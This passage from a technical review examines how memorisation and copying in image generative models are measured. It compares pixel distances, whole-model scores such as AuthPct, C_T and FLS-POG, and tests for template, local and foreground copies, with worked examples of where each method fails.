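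Kriplani and colleagues' models may also have copied less. They trained for 500 epochs on 50,000 pictures, which is 25 million images counting repeats, while the published model that yielded 301 images had processed 64 million. Nasr and colleagues found that a model's training images became easier to identify as training went on, so a shorter run probably produces fewer copies.

The difference in formulas doesn't explain the conflict, since Stein and colleagues' version should be worse for blurry images. If a plain grey generated image is compared with unrelated training images of equal brightness and a contrast of 0.1, it is 0.1 from each of them, but they are 0.14 from one another. Stein and colleagues' score is then 0.71, even though no training image is closer than the rest. Dividing by the generated image's own distances, as Kriplani and colleagues did, gives 1 before the factor $\alpha$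 is applied. A cut-off tuned by hand could exclude such images, which suggests that the tuning accounts for much of the larger study's result.

Kriplani and colleagues repeated the search with images cut into patches, hoping to remove the plain pictures, but their distance measure may have favoured them. As they describe it, the distance between two images was the largest distance between any patch of one and any patch of the other. By that definition, even a perfect copy of a picture with a bright sky and dark ground would get a high distance, because the sky is compared with the ground. A single-colour image has no such contrast and would get a low distance. Their code may have compared only patches in the same position, as Nasr and colleagues presumably did with their tiles. The search without patches also produced mainly single-colour images, so the patch distance can't be the whole explanation.

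I think both findings can be right. A person who tunes the cut-off and inspects the matches can find real copies with the calibrated distance, as Stein and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The same measure can still rank plain images above everything else when copies are scarce. Kriplani and colleagues' result is a good reason not to trust an uninspected count, and they recommend checking pixel matches by hand. Stein and colleagues are similarly cautious. They say that no single setting of $k$ and the cut-off worked for all their models and datasets, so they don't think the resulting rates should be used to compare models. Yet they ask developers to publish such rates for new models, and readers will compare them.

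Neither study reports how many copies the measure missed or what share of its matches people rejected. Stein and colleagues released their generated images, so someone could apply both formulas to them and have people label the matches without knowing the scores. Until then, a tester can estimate the false-match rate with unseen real images, as for an encoder. This needs care with CIFAR-10, because its official test set contains near-duplicates of training images that would look like false matches. Reporting results separately for low-contrast images also helps, because a few plain skies could otherwise account for most of the copying rate.

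## Scores for a whole model

Counting copies requires a threshold and usually a person to check the matches. Some researchers have tried to avoid both by computing a single score from the features of a whole set of generated images. The AuthPct score uses only generated and training images. The $C_T$ score and FLS-POG also use held-out images, which are real images from the same source that the model never trained on. If generated images are closer to the training images than held-out images are, the model may be reproducing its training data.

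Stein and colleagues searched 41 models for copies and also tested all three scores. They concluded that none of the scores reliably measures memorisation. Buchanan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that scientists disagree about feature-based tests.

### AuthPct

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel et al., 2021) models each image from a generator as new with probability $A$, and otherwise as a training image with a little noise added. AuthPct is an estimate of $A$, written as a percentage.

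For a generated image $g$, let $t$ be the nearest training image, and let $t'$ be the training image nearest to $t$. All distances are between features. The image $g$ counts as authentic if

$$\lVert g-t\rVert>\lVert t-t'\rVert$$

and AuthPct is the percentage of generated images that meet this condition. If $g$ is 3 away from $t$, and $t$ is 5 away from its own nearest neighbour, $g$ counts as a copy. If $t$ has a neighbour only 2 away, $g$ counts as authentic.

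A new image often fails the condition even when the training set is large, though Alaa and colleagues wrongly assume that it almost never does. An image fails when $g$ and $t$ are each other's nearest neighbours among the training images plus $g$. A new image from the same source as the training images is one more point among them, and in any such collection a large share of points belong to mutual pairs. For points spread evenly in two dimensions the share is about 62%, and it falls towards 50% as the number of dimensions grows. Adding training images doesn't change the share, because both distances in the condition shrink together. On evenly spread data, a perfect generator that never copied would therefore have an AuthPct between 38% and 50%, not near 100%.

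Alaa and colleagues applied their method to synthetic records of COVID-19 patients, and took a score of 0.4 to mean that 60% of the patients might have had personal information exposed. A generator that copied nobody could get much the same score. The rule does respond to crude copying. In a competition to produce synthetic intensive-care records, the winning entry had just added noise to the real ones, and it ranked among the least authentic of the 16 submissions. Alaa and colleagues also compared two image generators, but reported quality and variety, not authenticity.

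### The C_T score

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) measures the distance from each generated image and each held-out image to its nearest training image. Each generated image is then paired with each held-out image, and $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set. For example, if two generated images are at distances 1 and 4, and two held-out images are at 3 and 5, only one of the four pairs (4 against 3) qualifies, so $\Delta=0.25$. A perfect model would have $\Delta\approx0.5$.

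A standard statistical test, the Mann-Whitney test, turns this share into a z-score. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images,

$$Z=\Big(\Delta-\tfrac12\Big)\sqrt{\frac{12\,mn}{m+n+1}}$$

A model might copy one kind of image and do badly on another, so Meehan and colleagues first divide the feature space into cells by grouping nearby training images. They compute a separate $Z_\pi$ in each cell $\pi$ and average the results, weighting each cell by its share $p_\pi$ of the held-out images:

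$$C_T=\frac{\sum_\pi p_\pi Z_\pi}{\sum_\pi p_\pi}$$

The sums omit cells with too few generated images. A score far below zero is supposed to indicate copying, and a score far above zero means the generated images are too far from the training data, which Meehan and colleagues call underfitting.

The score measures how strong the statistical evidence is, not how much the model copies. If a model has $\Delta=0.45$ and there is just one cell, its score is −3.9 with 1,000 images in each group and −12.2 with 10,000. Scores are comparable only if the numbers of images and cells match.

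Rare copying hardly affects the score. If 1% of a model's images are exact copies and the rest are perfect, $\Delta$ is 0.495, and with 10,000 images in each group the score is −1.2. If the other 99% are slightly too far from the training set, so that they are farther away than a held-out image 51% of the time, the score rises to +1.2 and no longer shows any sign of the copies. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) demonstrates this problem on artificial two-dimensional data with a generator that mixed copies with points far from the training data. The two groups largely cancelled out, and Meehan and colleagues' test missed the copying at the lower rates, even though the comparison used only the most suspicious cell. A method that examined the surroundings of each training point separately detected the copying every time.

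Smaller cells would reduce the cancelling, but each cell needs at least about 20 images of each kind. In an experiment on single ImageNet classes, Meehan and colleagues had 50 held-out images per class, enough for only three cells.

### FLS-POG

Jiralerspong, Bose and Gidel (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Score*, place a Gaussian bump on the features of each generated image, and use the average of these bumps as an estimate of the model's distribution:

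$$p(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal N\big(f(x);\,f(g_j),\,\sigma_j^2 I\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $g_j$ is a generated image and $\sigma_j$ is the width of its bump. The widths are chosen to maximise the likelihood of the training images. If a bump accounts for a single training image at distance $\delta$, and there are $D$ features, the best width is $\delta/\sqrt D$. With 100 features, this is 0.5 at a distance of 5 and 0.1 at a distance of 1. An exact copy gets a width of zero, so its bump becomes an infinitely sharp spike on the training image and contributes nothing to the likelihood of any other image. A model that copies a lot therefore gives held-out images a low likelihood. The feature likelihood score (FLS) is this held-out likelihood, rescaled.

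FLS combines quality, variety and copying in one number. To isolate copying, Stein and colleagues used FLS-POG, the percentage of overfit Gaussians. If $\ell_j$ is the log-likelihood that bump $j$ gives to a set of images, then

$$\text{FLS-POG}=\frac{100}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\ell_j(\text{training})>\ell_j(\text{held-out})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A higher percentage is supposed to mean more memorisation. But a perfect model won't score exactly 50%, because the widths were tuned to the training images, which favours them. The count also treats a bump that fits the training images slightly better the same as a spike on an exact copy. If 60% of bumps count as overfit without any copying, and then 5% of the images become copies, the score rises only to 62%.

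### Increasingly faithful reconstructions

Stein and colleagues began their audit with an easy case, a 62-layer variational autoencoder trained on portraits. This type of generator builds an image from many layers of random values. Given a training portrait, the model can infer layer values that would reproduce it. They used the inferred values for a chosen number of layers, starting from the first, and random values for the rest. With no inferred layers, the model produced an ordinary generated portrait, and with 41 it closely reproduced the training portrait. The researchers made 30,000 images at each of eight settings and computed the scores from DINOv2 features, using 63,000 training and 7,000 held-out images.

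AuthPct fell from almost 100% with no inferred layers to 20% with 41. $C_T$ was positive below depth 15 and increasingly negative above it. FLS-POG rose with depth, but too little to indicate the near-exact reproductions at depth 41.

In this test, all the images in a set are equally faithful reconstructions, so their effects on the score don't cancel out and copying isn't rare. The images also became more realistic as they became more faithful, because the inferred values came from real portraits, and this could account for part of AuthPct's fall. Real held-out images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had an AuthPct of about 70%, so a generator of new, perfectly realistic portraits would probably score well below 100% too. A drop to 20% is still too large to attribute to realism alone.

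### Thirteen CIFAR-10 models

The next step was to compare the scores with copying rates that Stein and colleagues had measured for 13 models by calibrated pixel distance. If the scores work, models with higher copying rates should have lower AuthPct, lower $C_T$ and higher FLS-POG. Whether they did depended on the encoder:

| Encoder | AuthPct | $C_T$ | FLS-POG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Expected direction | Expected direction | No pattern |
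| SwAV | Expected direction | Expected direction | Expected direction |
| CLIP | No pattern | Slight, expected direction | No pattern |
| MAE | No pattern | No clear pattern | Slight, expected direction |
| data2vec | Weak, expected direction | Expected direction | Weak, expected direction |
| DINOv2 | No strong pattern | No strong pattern | No strong pattern |

SwAV was the only encoder for which all three scores behaved as intended. It learns from unlabelled pictures by assigning different views of a picture to the same cluster, which gives no obvious reason to expect this result. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 for judging realism, but all three scores did poorly with it.

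Even if a score follows the copying rate across the CIFAR-10 models as expected, this is weak evidence that it detects copying. The more complex models copied more, but they also made more realistic images, so a score that responded only to realism would show the same trend.

The values are more informative than the trends. This table shows them for five of the models and for the real test images, using DINOv2 features. The second column is the share of wrong answers when people judged whether single images were real or generated, so guessing would give 50%.

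| Images | Human error | AuthPct | $C_T$ | FLS-POG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow | 9% | 76.7 | 49.2 | 10.1 |
| ACGAN | 15% | 82.4 | 59.9 | 13.9 |
| BigGAN | 39% | 94.0 | 62.6 | −0.8 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 40% | 93.0 | 51.9 | 0.9 |
| PFGM++ | 44% | 92.0 | 43.2 | 0.7 |
| Real test images | – | 72.2 | – | – |

All 13 $C_T$ scores are above 43, which should mean that the generated images are much too far from the training data, yet most of these models produced nearly exact copies. Among the models, AuthPct is lowest for ResFlow, which has the least convincing images and was among the models less likely to copy. AuthPct is even lower for the real test images, 28% of which count as copies. CIFAR-10's test set contains some near-duplicates of training images, but the mutual-pair problem more likely explains such a high figure. FLS-POG is highest for some of the weakest models.

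The negative value for BigGAN can't be a percentage, so the published FLS-POG figures must come from a formula somewhat different from the definition, perhaps one that subtracts a baseline. Anyone who reports this score should say which code produced it.

### Replacing the training set

A direct way to test whether a score depends on copying is to compute it against images the model can't have copied. Stein and colleagues did this by computing scores against the CIFAR-10 test set instead of the training set. For $C_T$, which already needs held-out images, they split the test set in two and used one half in place of the training set.

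The results for AuthPct and $C_T$ closely followed the original ones. If copying had been driving the scores, both should have risen, most of all for the models that copied most. The differences between the 13 models on these two scores therefore come mostly from something other than copying.

The experiment can't show that copies have no effect on the scores. AuthPct counts an exact copy as not authentic, unless the training image has a duplicate. But if 1% of a model's images were copies and 92% of the others counted as authentic, AuthPct would be 91.1% when measured against the training set and 92% against a set with no copies. This difference would be too small to see on a graph where the models range from 77% to 94%.

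Stein and colleagues left FLS-POG out of the experiment because, they say, it doesn't use the training set. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of FLS-POG, since the widths of the bumps come from fitting the training images. A similar check on it should therefore be possible.

A reported AuthPct of 85% means little unless it is compared with the AuthPct of real held-out images and with the model's own AuthPct against a held-out set of the same size as the training set.

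### Copying and loss of variety

Stein and colleagues used two-dimensional points to see which other properties affect the scores. They drew 1,000 training points and 1,000 held-out points from a mixture of five Gaussian clusters, then 1,000 points from each of six simulated generators. One generator was perfect and drew new points from the true mixture. Another had lost almost all variety and returned only the centres of the five clusters. A third had memorised its data and returned training points. The other three had clusters that were too wide, by factors of 1.5, 3 and 4.5.

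| Generator | AuthPct | $C_T$ | FLS-POG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 41.2 | −0.23 | 60.1 |
| Cluster centres only | 20.0 | −16.14 | 60.0 |
| Memorised | 0.0 | −25.26 | 89.7 |
| 1.5 times too wide | 46.6 | 7.16 | 59.0 |
| 3 times too wide | 67.2 | 15.22 | 56.3 |
| 4.5 times too wide | 77.3 | 18.42 | 55.2 |

AuthPct labels 59% of the perfect generator's points as copies, close to the 62% expected for evenly spread points. The score improves as the generator gets worse, so a tester using it to choose between models would tend to pick the one with the poorer fit.

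$C_T$ is correct for the perfect generator but strongly negative for the one that returns only cluster centres, even though none of these centres is a training point. Training points are densest at the centre of a cluster, so a point there usually has a training point nearby. The effect can be stronger with many features. In a round Gaussian cloud with $D$ dimensions and standard deviation $\sigma$, two random points are typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ apart, but the centre is only about $\sigma\sqrt D$ from each. A bland, average image can therefore be closer to every training image than a real new image is to any of them.

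The result for this generator comes from only five different points. An AuthPct of 20% probably means that one of the five passed, so another draw could easily have given 0% or 40%. However, Stein and colleagues' published scores for real models include a much larger example of the same effect. They generated ImageNet pictures twice with the same network, DiT-XL-2, changing only the guidance, a setting that makes pictures match their class more closely but reduces variety. By one measure, 100 pictures of a class were as varied as 14 completely different pictures at the lower setting, and as varied as fewer than six at the higher setting. $C_T$ fell from 34.3 to −43.3, and AuthPct from 85.5% to 61.5%.

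Both sets came from the same trained network, so it had retained the same information about its training images in each case. Stronger guidance might have made it produce more copies, but the search for pixel-level copies found no conclusive ones from any ImageNet model. Loss of variety more plausibly explains most of the change.

It also casts doubt on some of the original evidence for $C_T$. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN on photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. They varied the model's truncation threshold, which limits how unusual its random inputs can be and so controls the variety of its images. $C_T$ stayed well below zero until the threshold was almost at its maximum, so they concluded that the model puts too much probability near its training images. But restricted variety alone could produce negative scores. The two cells they show as examples of copying had z-scores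 of only −1.46 and −1.00, which chance would often produce.

### The modified C_T score

$C_T$ does not separate lost variety from copying because it compares the distances of generated and held-out images to the training set. If the generated images have drifted to the centre of the data, only their distances change. Stein and colleagues therefore exchange the roles of the generated and training images. Their modified score uses the distance from each training image and each held-out image to the nearest generated image. One passage in their paper describes the exchange as between training and test images, but their formula clearly exchanges generated and training images.

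Training and held-out images come from the same source, so a generator that returns only cluster centres is about equally far from both, while one that copies is closer to the training images. In the two-dimensional example, the modified score was 0.05 for the perfect generator, −0.86 for the cluster centres and −16.71 for the memorised points. On the CIFAR-10 models, the modified score moved in the expected direction with every encoder in the earlier table except Inception, most clearly with CLIP and MAE.

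Stein and colleagues still found that the score didn't correlate well with the measured copying rates. With DINOv2 features, the scores for the 13 CIFAR-10 models ranged only from −1.56 to 0.56. They used three cells, and the average of three independent z-scores has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so few of these scores can be distinguished from chance. The scores for the 11 ImageNet models ranged from −5.16 to −1.52. Taken at face value, they would mean that copying is worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, the opposite of the pixel search's result.

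Rare copying can have little effect on the score. Nicholas Carlini's team extracted 301 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images from a published diffusion model. Suppose the modified score were calculated using all of the million or so images that the team generated, 10,000 held-out images and three equal cells, and the model were otherwise perfect. The 301 copied images would have distances near zero, which would lower the share of comparisons in which the training image has the larger distance from 50% to 49.7%. The score would be about −0.55, which is within ordinary chance variation. Thousands of training images would have to be copied to produce a score that chance could not plausibly explain.

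### A later comparison, and the choice of encoder

Jiralerspong and colleagues revised their method after the audit appeared. They renamed it Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), switched to DINOv2 on Stein and colleagues' advice, and measured overfitting as the FLD for the training set minus the FLD for the test set. A lower FLD means a better fit, so a negative difference means the generated images fit the training set better than the test set.

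They tested this difference on sets with known copies, made by replacing a growing share of CIFAR-10 images generated by PFGM++ with training images. They applied the same edit, such as a blur or a crop, to every image in a set so that quality and variety stayed roughly constant. The FLD difference was the only measure that detected the copying under every edit, though less clearly when the edit was large. $C_T$ detected it under all except the largest edits, but only once copies made up a substantial share of the set. AuthPct moved in the right direction but never reached a level that would indicate overfitting.

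This is better than FLS-POG's result in the audit, but it comes from the method's developers and from sets that could contain any proportion of copies, up to 100%. On real models, the FLD difference depended on the encoder. For PFGM++ it was −0.35 with DINOv2, which indicates overfitting, and 0.06 with Inception, which doesn't. $C_T$ also depended on the encoder. For a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, it was 33.6 with DINOv2 and −21.5 with Inception.

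Jiralerspong and colleagues suspect that Inception responds differently to ImageNet's training images because it was trained on them. They suggest this is why many ImageNet models got better likelihoods than real training images did. The same effect would distort $C_T$, which relies on training and held-out images having comparable features. A tester should therefore avoid an encoder that was trained on the generator's training images but not on the held-out ones. DINOv2 may not be safe either, since its training data combined several common datasets.

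### What the audit means for image-by-image tests

Buchanan and colleagues mention disagreement about tests that compare the features of generated images with those of training images, after citing the SSCD paper. The audit tested nine encoders (Inception, SwAV, CLIP, MAE, data2vec, DINOv2 and three others), but not SSCD. The measures that failed were scores for whole sets of images. The audit shows that researchers disagree about those scores, but it gives no error rate for SSCD matching at any threshold.

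Averaging also causes most of the failures. When a test counts the images above a strict threshold, a distant image can't cancel a close one, and a rate of 0.1% is detectable in a large enough sample. Loss of variety can still cause false matches, because a generator that makes only typical theatre curtains will come close to some real ones. But a tester can look at those matches, which isn't possible with a $C_T$ of −43 alone because it doesn't identify any particular pair.

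Stein and colleagues also ran a small image-by-image search with DINOv2 features. On the larger datasets, it found matches that looked much like those from the pixel search. Most were in classes whose training images closely resemble one another, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they were exact copies. Jiralerspong and colleagues got clearer results on CIFAR-10 by ranking generated images by the highest density that each one's bump gave to any training image. The top of the ranking contained near-copies for every model they examined, many of them of a car that occurs several times in the training set. For PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, near-copies still appeared 1% of the way down the ranking. The bumps behind FLS-POG were therefore quite good at finding individual copies, even though FLS-POG was the weakest of the three scores in the audit.

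The audit is also limited because its comparison of 13 models relies on the hand-tuned calibrated pixel distance, which can favour plain images and which Stein and colleagues themselves think unsuitable for comparing models. A score could look bad in that comparison because the distance was wrong. The other evidence avoids this problem, since the reconstructions and the two-dimensional data have known answers, and no copying rates are needed to see that the scores hardly change when the training set is replaced. The case against AuthPct and $C_T$ as measures of memorisation would therefore hold even if the distance were a poor measure of copying.

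AuthPct is also closer than it seems to the yardstick, Stein and colleagues' calibrated distance. If the average in that distance covers only one neighbour and the cut-off is 1, the test is the AuthPct rule applied to pixels instead of features. For points spread evenly in ten dimensions, a cut-off of 1 flags just over half of all new images, while a cut-off of 0.5 flags only one in 1,024. Real features aren't spread evenly, so a tester would have to measure the false-match rate on held-out images. But much of AuthPct's failure could be due to a very lenient cut-off, in which case it is weak evidence about whether distances between features can identify copies.

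## Partial copies and look-alikes

Comparing individual images avoids the averaging that causes most failures of whole-model scores, but it can still miss a copy that matches the original in only one region. It can also wrongly flag a new picture as a copy when its subject always looks much the same.

### Template copies

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces a training image almost intact but varies the colour or detail in a fixed region. Many of the training images involved come from online shops. For example, one series shows the same room with many different carpets, and Stable Diffusion generates that room with a carpet that varies between outputs.

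Whole-image pixel distance can miss a copy that changes only part of the picture. Suppose a generated image matches a training image exactly except for a carpet, which covers 40% of the picture and has pixel values that differ by 0.3. The distance is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.3^2}\approx0.19$. All the Stable Diffusion copies that Nicholas Carlini's team confirmed by pixel distance were within 0.15 of the original, so their criterion would reject this one.

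Webster's remedy is to leave the carpet out of the comparison. Let $g$ be the generated image, $t_k$ its $k$-th nearest training image by CLIP features, and $m$ a mask that is 0 where the training pictures in the series vary and 1 elsewhere. The distance is then

$$\min_k\,\lVert m\odot(g-t_k)\rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the carpet example this is zero. The search for neighbours is necessary because many captions lead to many versions of the room, so the training image paired with the prompt may not be the closest one.

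These are the numbers of copies that Webster confirmed for four models:

| Model | Duplicates removed from training data? | Exact copy of the prompt's own image | Exact copy of another image | Template copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Deep Image Floyd | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The rows do not show copying rates, and Webster tried only about 100 prompts on Midjourney. The paper's text also reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, although its table lists four. Even so, the second row shows a clear pattern. Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, exact copies of the prompt's own image fell by 94%, but template copies fell by only 53%. Removing duplicates deletes pictures that are nearly identical as a whole, so it misses two rooms with different carpets. A test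 that recognises only whole-image copies would therefore make deduplication look more effective than it was.

The masked comparison can miss obvious copies. Webster shows examples where the model had cropped the picture differently or distorted it slightly. The comparison also can't match a patch that has moved, and it matched some pictures that showed only texture, which Webster removed by hand.

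### Copies confined to a region

An encoder such as SSCD summarises the whole picture in one vector, so a copied region has to compete with everything around it. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a generated image comes from one training photograph and the rest is unrelated, and that the features are the average of the two parts' features, weighted by area. If those two sets of features have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine similarity to the copied photograph is

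$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

The copied region must cover about 37% of the picture to reach a threshold of 0.5, and about half to reach 0.7.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, measured the effect on 100 well-known artworks, album covers and photographs. They pasted part of each into other pictures from the set and computed each result's SSCD similarity to the source. They also tested their own patch-based score.

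| Share copied | Simple model | Average SSCD similarity | Average patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When a quarter of the picture was copied, no source image averaged more than 0.48 over its composites, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of these copies. These low scores are compatible with SSCD's respectable results at ranking pasted objects, since a score of 0.22 can still be the highest in a small reference set. (In the first row, each image was compared with itself, which should give exactly 1, so some processing step presumably altered the images.)

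For the patch score, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and compute features for every patch with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The score is the share of generated patches with a similarity above 0.6 to at least one patch anywhere in the reference image. Unlike the split-product, it can detect a copied object that has moved, and it rises almost in proportion to the copied area.

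However, the patch score is useful only for checking a shortlist, not for searching millions of images. Unrelated pictures average 0.02, which means that one patch matches by chance in about every three comparisons, so a thousand unrelated training images would produce about 300 chance matches. The shortlist also has to be long, because the true source may rank well below the top when only a quarter of it survives. Pizzi and colleagues likewise warn that a single vector for the whole image has trouble with collages in which the copied part is small, and they say that such cases may need methods that match local details.

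The problem is less severe with real copies. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 16 images from each of 300 of Webster's prompts, and labelled every image by hand as a global copy, a local copy or not a copy. With a threshold of 0.5, SSCD had an F1 score of 1.000 on global copies and 0.940 on local ones. If all the errors were missed copies, SSCD missed about 11% of the local copies. Some of the missed images differed only slightly from detected ones, in parts of the picture that the model had not copied.

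The improved test calls an image a copy if its SSCD similarity is at least 0.5 or if its pixel distance within the copied region is small. This raised the F1 on local copies to 0.995. But the same rule with pixel distance over the whole image reached 0.991, so most of the gain came from adding a second measure and little from restricting it to the copied region. The rule can only add to the copies SSCD finds, so it can't correct SSCD's false alarms.

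The region comes from the generator's attention values. While removing noise, Stable Diffusion computes how much attention each part of the image gives to each element of the prompt. In the last step, attention to the marker that ends the prompt is normally close to zero, but Chen, Liu and colleagues found that it stays high where the model is copying, so they use these values as the mask. Anyone reusing the published formula should rescale the mask first, because a mask with values near zero would make the distance small even for a new image.

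Later measurements suggest that the mask is only roughly right. *TACO* compared several such masks with the true copied regions by their overlap, which is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. On local copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attention mask had an average overlap of 0.693, while marking the entire picture as copied would have scored 0.563. The paper's own method scored 0.942. It looks for places where the prompt's influence on the denoising changes sharply in response to small changes in the image, and keeps those that persist over the last two steps. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and they show where a copy probably is but not which training image it came from.

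### Foreground and background

Di and colleagues developed FB-Mem to tell copied foregrounds from less harmful copied backgrounds. It uses a segmentation network to divide the generated image and the training image into foreground and background, and measures similarity with MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM. If the whole images are similar enough, the method classifies the generated image as a verbatim copy. If not, it compares the foregrounds, then the backgrounds, and reports the first match that passes the threshold.

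Di and colleagues generated five images from each of Webster's 500 prompts and applied three existing methods for removing memorised content from a model's weights. The methods eliminated more than 90% of verbatim copies and most background copies, but many foreground copies remained. A whole-image test would have made these methods look almost completely successful. The researchers also found that, in a run with 20 images per prompt, the outputs of a single prompt matched as many as 17 different training images.

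The foreground comparison may produce false matches, because the published method blacks out everything outside the foreground and two black areas match perfectly. Two different objects that each cover a tenth of the picture could therefore get a high score. Stable Diffusion 3 showed little copying when given the same prompts, which suggests that such false matches were not common. Hand labels for foreground copies would show whether that is so, but the labels that Di and colleagues made distinguish only verbatim copies, template copies and other images. MS-SSIM also needs the two pictures to line up, so it will tend to miss an object that has moved.

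Those labels, on 1,500 images, provide a direct test of SSCD. It separated template copies from images that were not copies with an AUC of 0.992, and it found 99.3% of the template copies when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 0.343, which means it found about one template copy in five if there were no false alarms.

This seems hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.940 that Chen, Liu and colleagues measured for local copies, since both groups used SSCD with a threshold of 0.5 on images from the same 300 prompts. One likely reason is that their reference images differed. Di and colleagues had 498, about one for each of Webster's 500 prompts. Chen, Liu and colleagues used folders that sometimes held several training images per prompt, so an image of a room with a red carpet was more likely to be compared with another such image. Di and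 colleagues may also have counted template copies scoring above 0.7, their threshold for verbatim copies, as errors.

The encoder ranked the template copies well, and most of the errors came from the fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold works with 498 reference images, but with millions it would produce far more chance matches.

### Common features before whole images

Some memorisation may not show up as a match between one generated image and one training image. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on strings of 16 symbols built by fixed rules. The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings and the training set contained 20,000, so a generated string that fully matches a training string is almost certainly a copy.

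Parts of strings are harder to judge, because a model that follows the rules fairly will sometimes produce a part that also occurs in the training set. The researchers therefore estimate how far the overlap exceeds what fair sampling would give. Let $f$ be the share of all valid parts of some type that occur in the training set. If the model generates $N_g$ valid parts and $N_c$ of them occur in the training set, the degree of partial memorisation is

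$$\lambda=\frac{N_c-N_g f}{N_g(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 20% of the valid parts occur in the training set, and that 360 of 1,000 generated parts do. Fair sampling would give 200, so $\lambda=160/800=0.2$. The model behaves as if it copied a fifth of its parts and sampled the rest fairly from all valid parts.

During training, $\lambda$ rose for half-strings before the model produced any detectable number of complete copies. It rose first for the half-strings built with the most common rule. A test on whole strings would have detected no memorisation at that stage. The training strings were all different, so removing duplicates would not have prevented the model from memorising half-strings.

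The evidence for photographs is less direct, because nobody can list all the valid parts of a face. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used 10,000 portraits from CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes such as baldness and lipstick, and trained a classifier to label the generated faces. The generated faces shifted towards common combinations of attributes before the share of copies began to rise. The model then copied portraits with those combinations before it copied the others. The shift shows a loss of variety, but a model could produce too many typical faces without reusing any part of a particular portrait. $\lambda$ has a similar limitation on the strings, because it counts every excess as copying, whatever the cause.

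The order in which the portraits appeared also seems to contradict Merger and Goldt's finding that models copied isolated CIFAR-10 images most, but the two studies measure different things. Merger and Goldt's isolated images were far from their neighbours in pixel space, and a portrait with common attributes can also be far from its neighbours in pixel space if its pose or lighting is unusual.

### Why look-alikes match

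False alarms arise in the opposite way, when two pictures share a great deal that neither took from the other. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the similarity between any two pictures of a subject comes from what all such pictures have in common. If $r$ is the similarity of what is individual about two pictures, their total similarity is

$$s=c+(1-c)\,r$$

For unrelated pictures $r$ is near zero on average, but a search keeps only the highest value, which is typically about 0.15 with 512 independent features and 1,300 training images of the subject. The best match for a new picture would then score about 0.57 for theatre curtains, where $c=0.5$, and about 0.23 for shopping carts, where $c=0.1$. A damaged copy of a shopping cart picture might score 0.55, so no single threshold could flag that copy without also flagging the new curtain picture.

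A model that has learned what theatre curtains look like will produce images that resemble training photographs, even if it has not memorised any particular one. This probably explains most of the inconclusive matches in Stein and colleagues' DINOv2 search of ImageNet models.

Pizzi and colleagues note that SSCD may also count different photographs of one landmark as copies, because the building supplies most of the content and visitors tend to photograph it from the same few places. SSCD is also imprecise on images made entirely of text. Some versions learned to ignore text added to a picture, and even versions without that training are somewhat insensitive to text. SSCD could therefore match two posters with the same design but different words, which matters when testing a model that generates posters or screenshots.

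Plain textures can also cause false matches. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) generated images from 100,000 captions written by real users and searched about 400 million training images for matches. Several matches had high SSCD scores only because the generated image had a simple texture. Pixel distance fails on single-colour pictures for a similar reason, so agreement between the two measures is weak evidence of copying when the picture is plain.

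### Degrees of copying and human judgement

Some researchers grade copies instead of only deciding whether an image is a copy. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) uses two grades. A "retrieve" copy has nearly the same content and layout as a training image, while a "style" copy keeps its overall look but shows different objects or shapes. The paper's detector combines three sets of features, for patches, general content and texture. It classifies an image as a copy when the similarity of the combined features exceeds 0.938, and as a retrieve copy if a weighted average of the three separate similarities also exceeds 0.970.

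They chose these values on about 1,200 pairs, of which about 25 were retrieve copies, 200 were style copies and 1,000 were not copies. Five annotators' judgements guided the second threshold. With only about 25 retrieve copies, a clean separation at 0.970 could easily fail on new images. A copying rate from this detector is not comparable with one from SSCD, because nearly nine tenths of the copies were style copies and Somepalli and colleagues excluded similarity of style from their definition of copying.

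The paper claims that the combined score agrees better with human judgement than other measures and remains stable when images are altered, but it gives no figure for that agreement. The evidence for stability is mixed. For one matching pair, covering 10% of the generated image lowered the SSCD similarity from 0.680 to 0.391, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the copy. The combined score fell from 0.974 to 0.748, far below its threshold of 0.938. Across ten kinds of alteration to that pair, the combined score stayed above its threshold three times and SSCD twice. The combined score looks steadier mainly because all its values are high. In another example, even the second- to fifth-ranked training images scored between 0.850 and 0.878.

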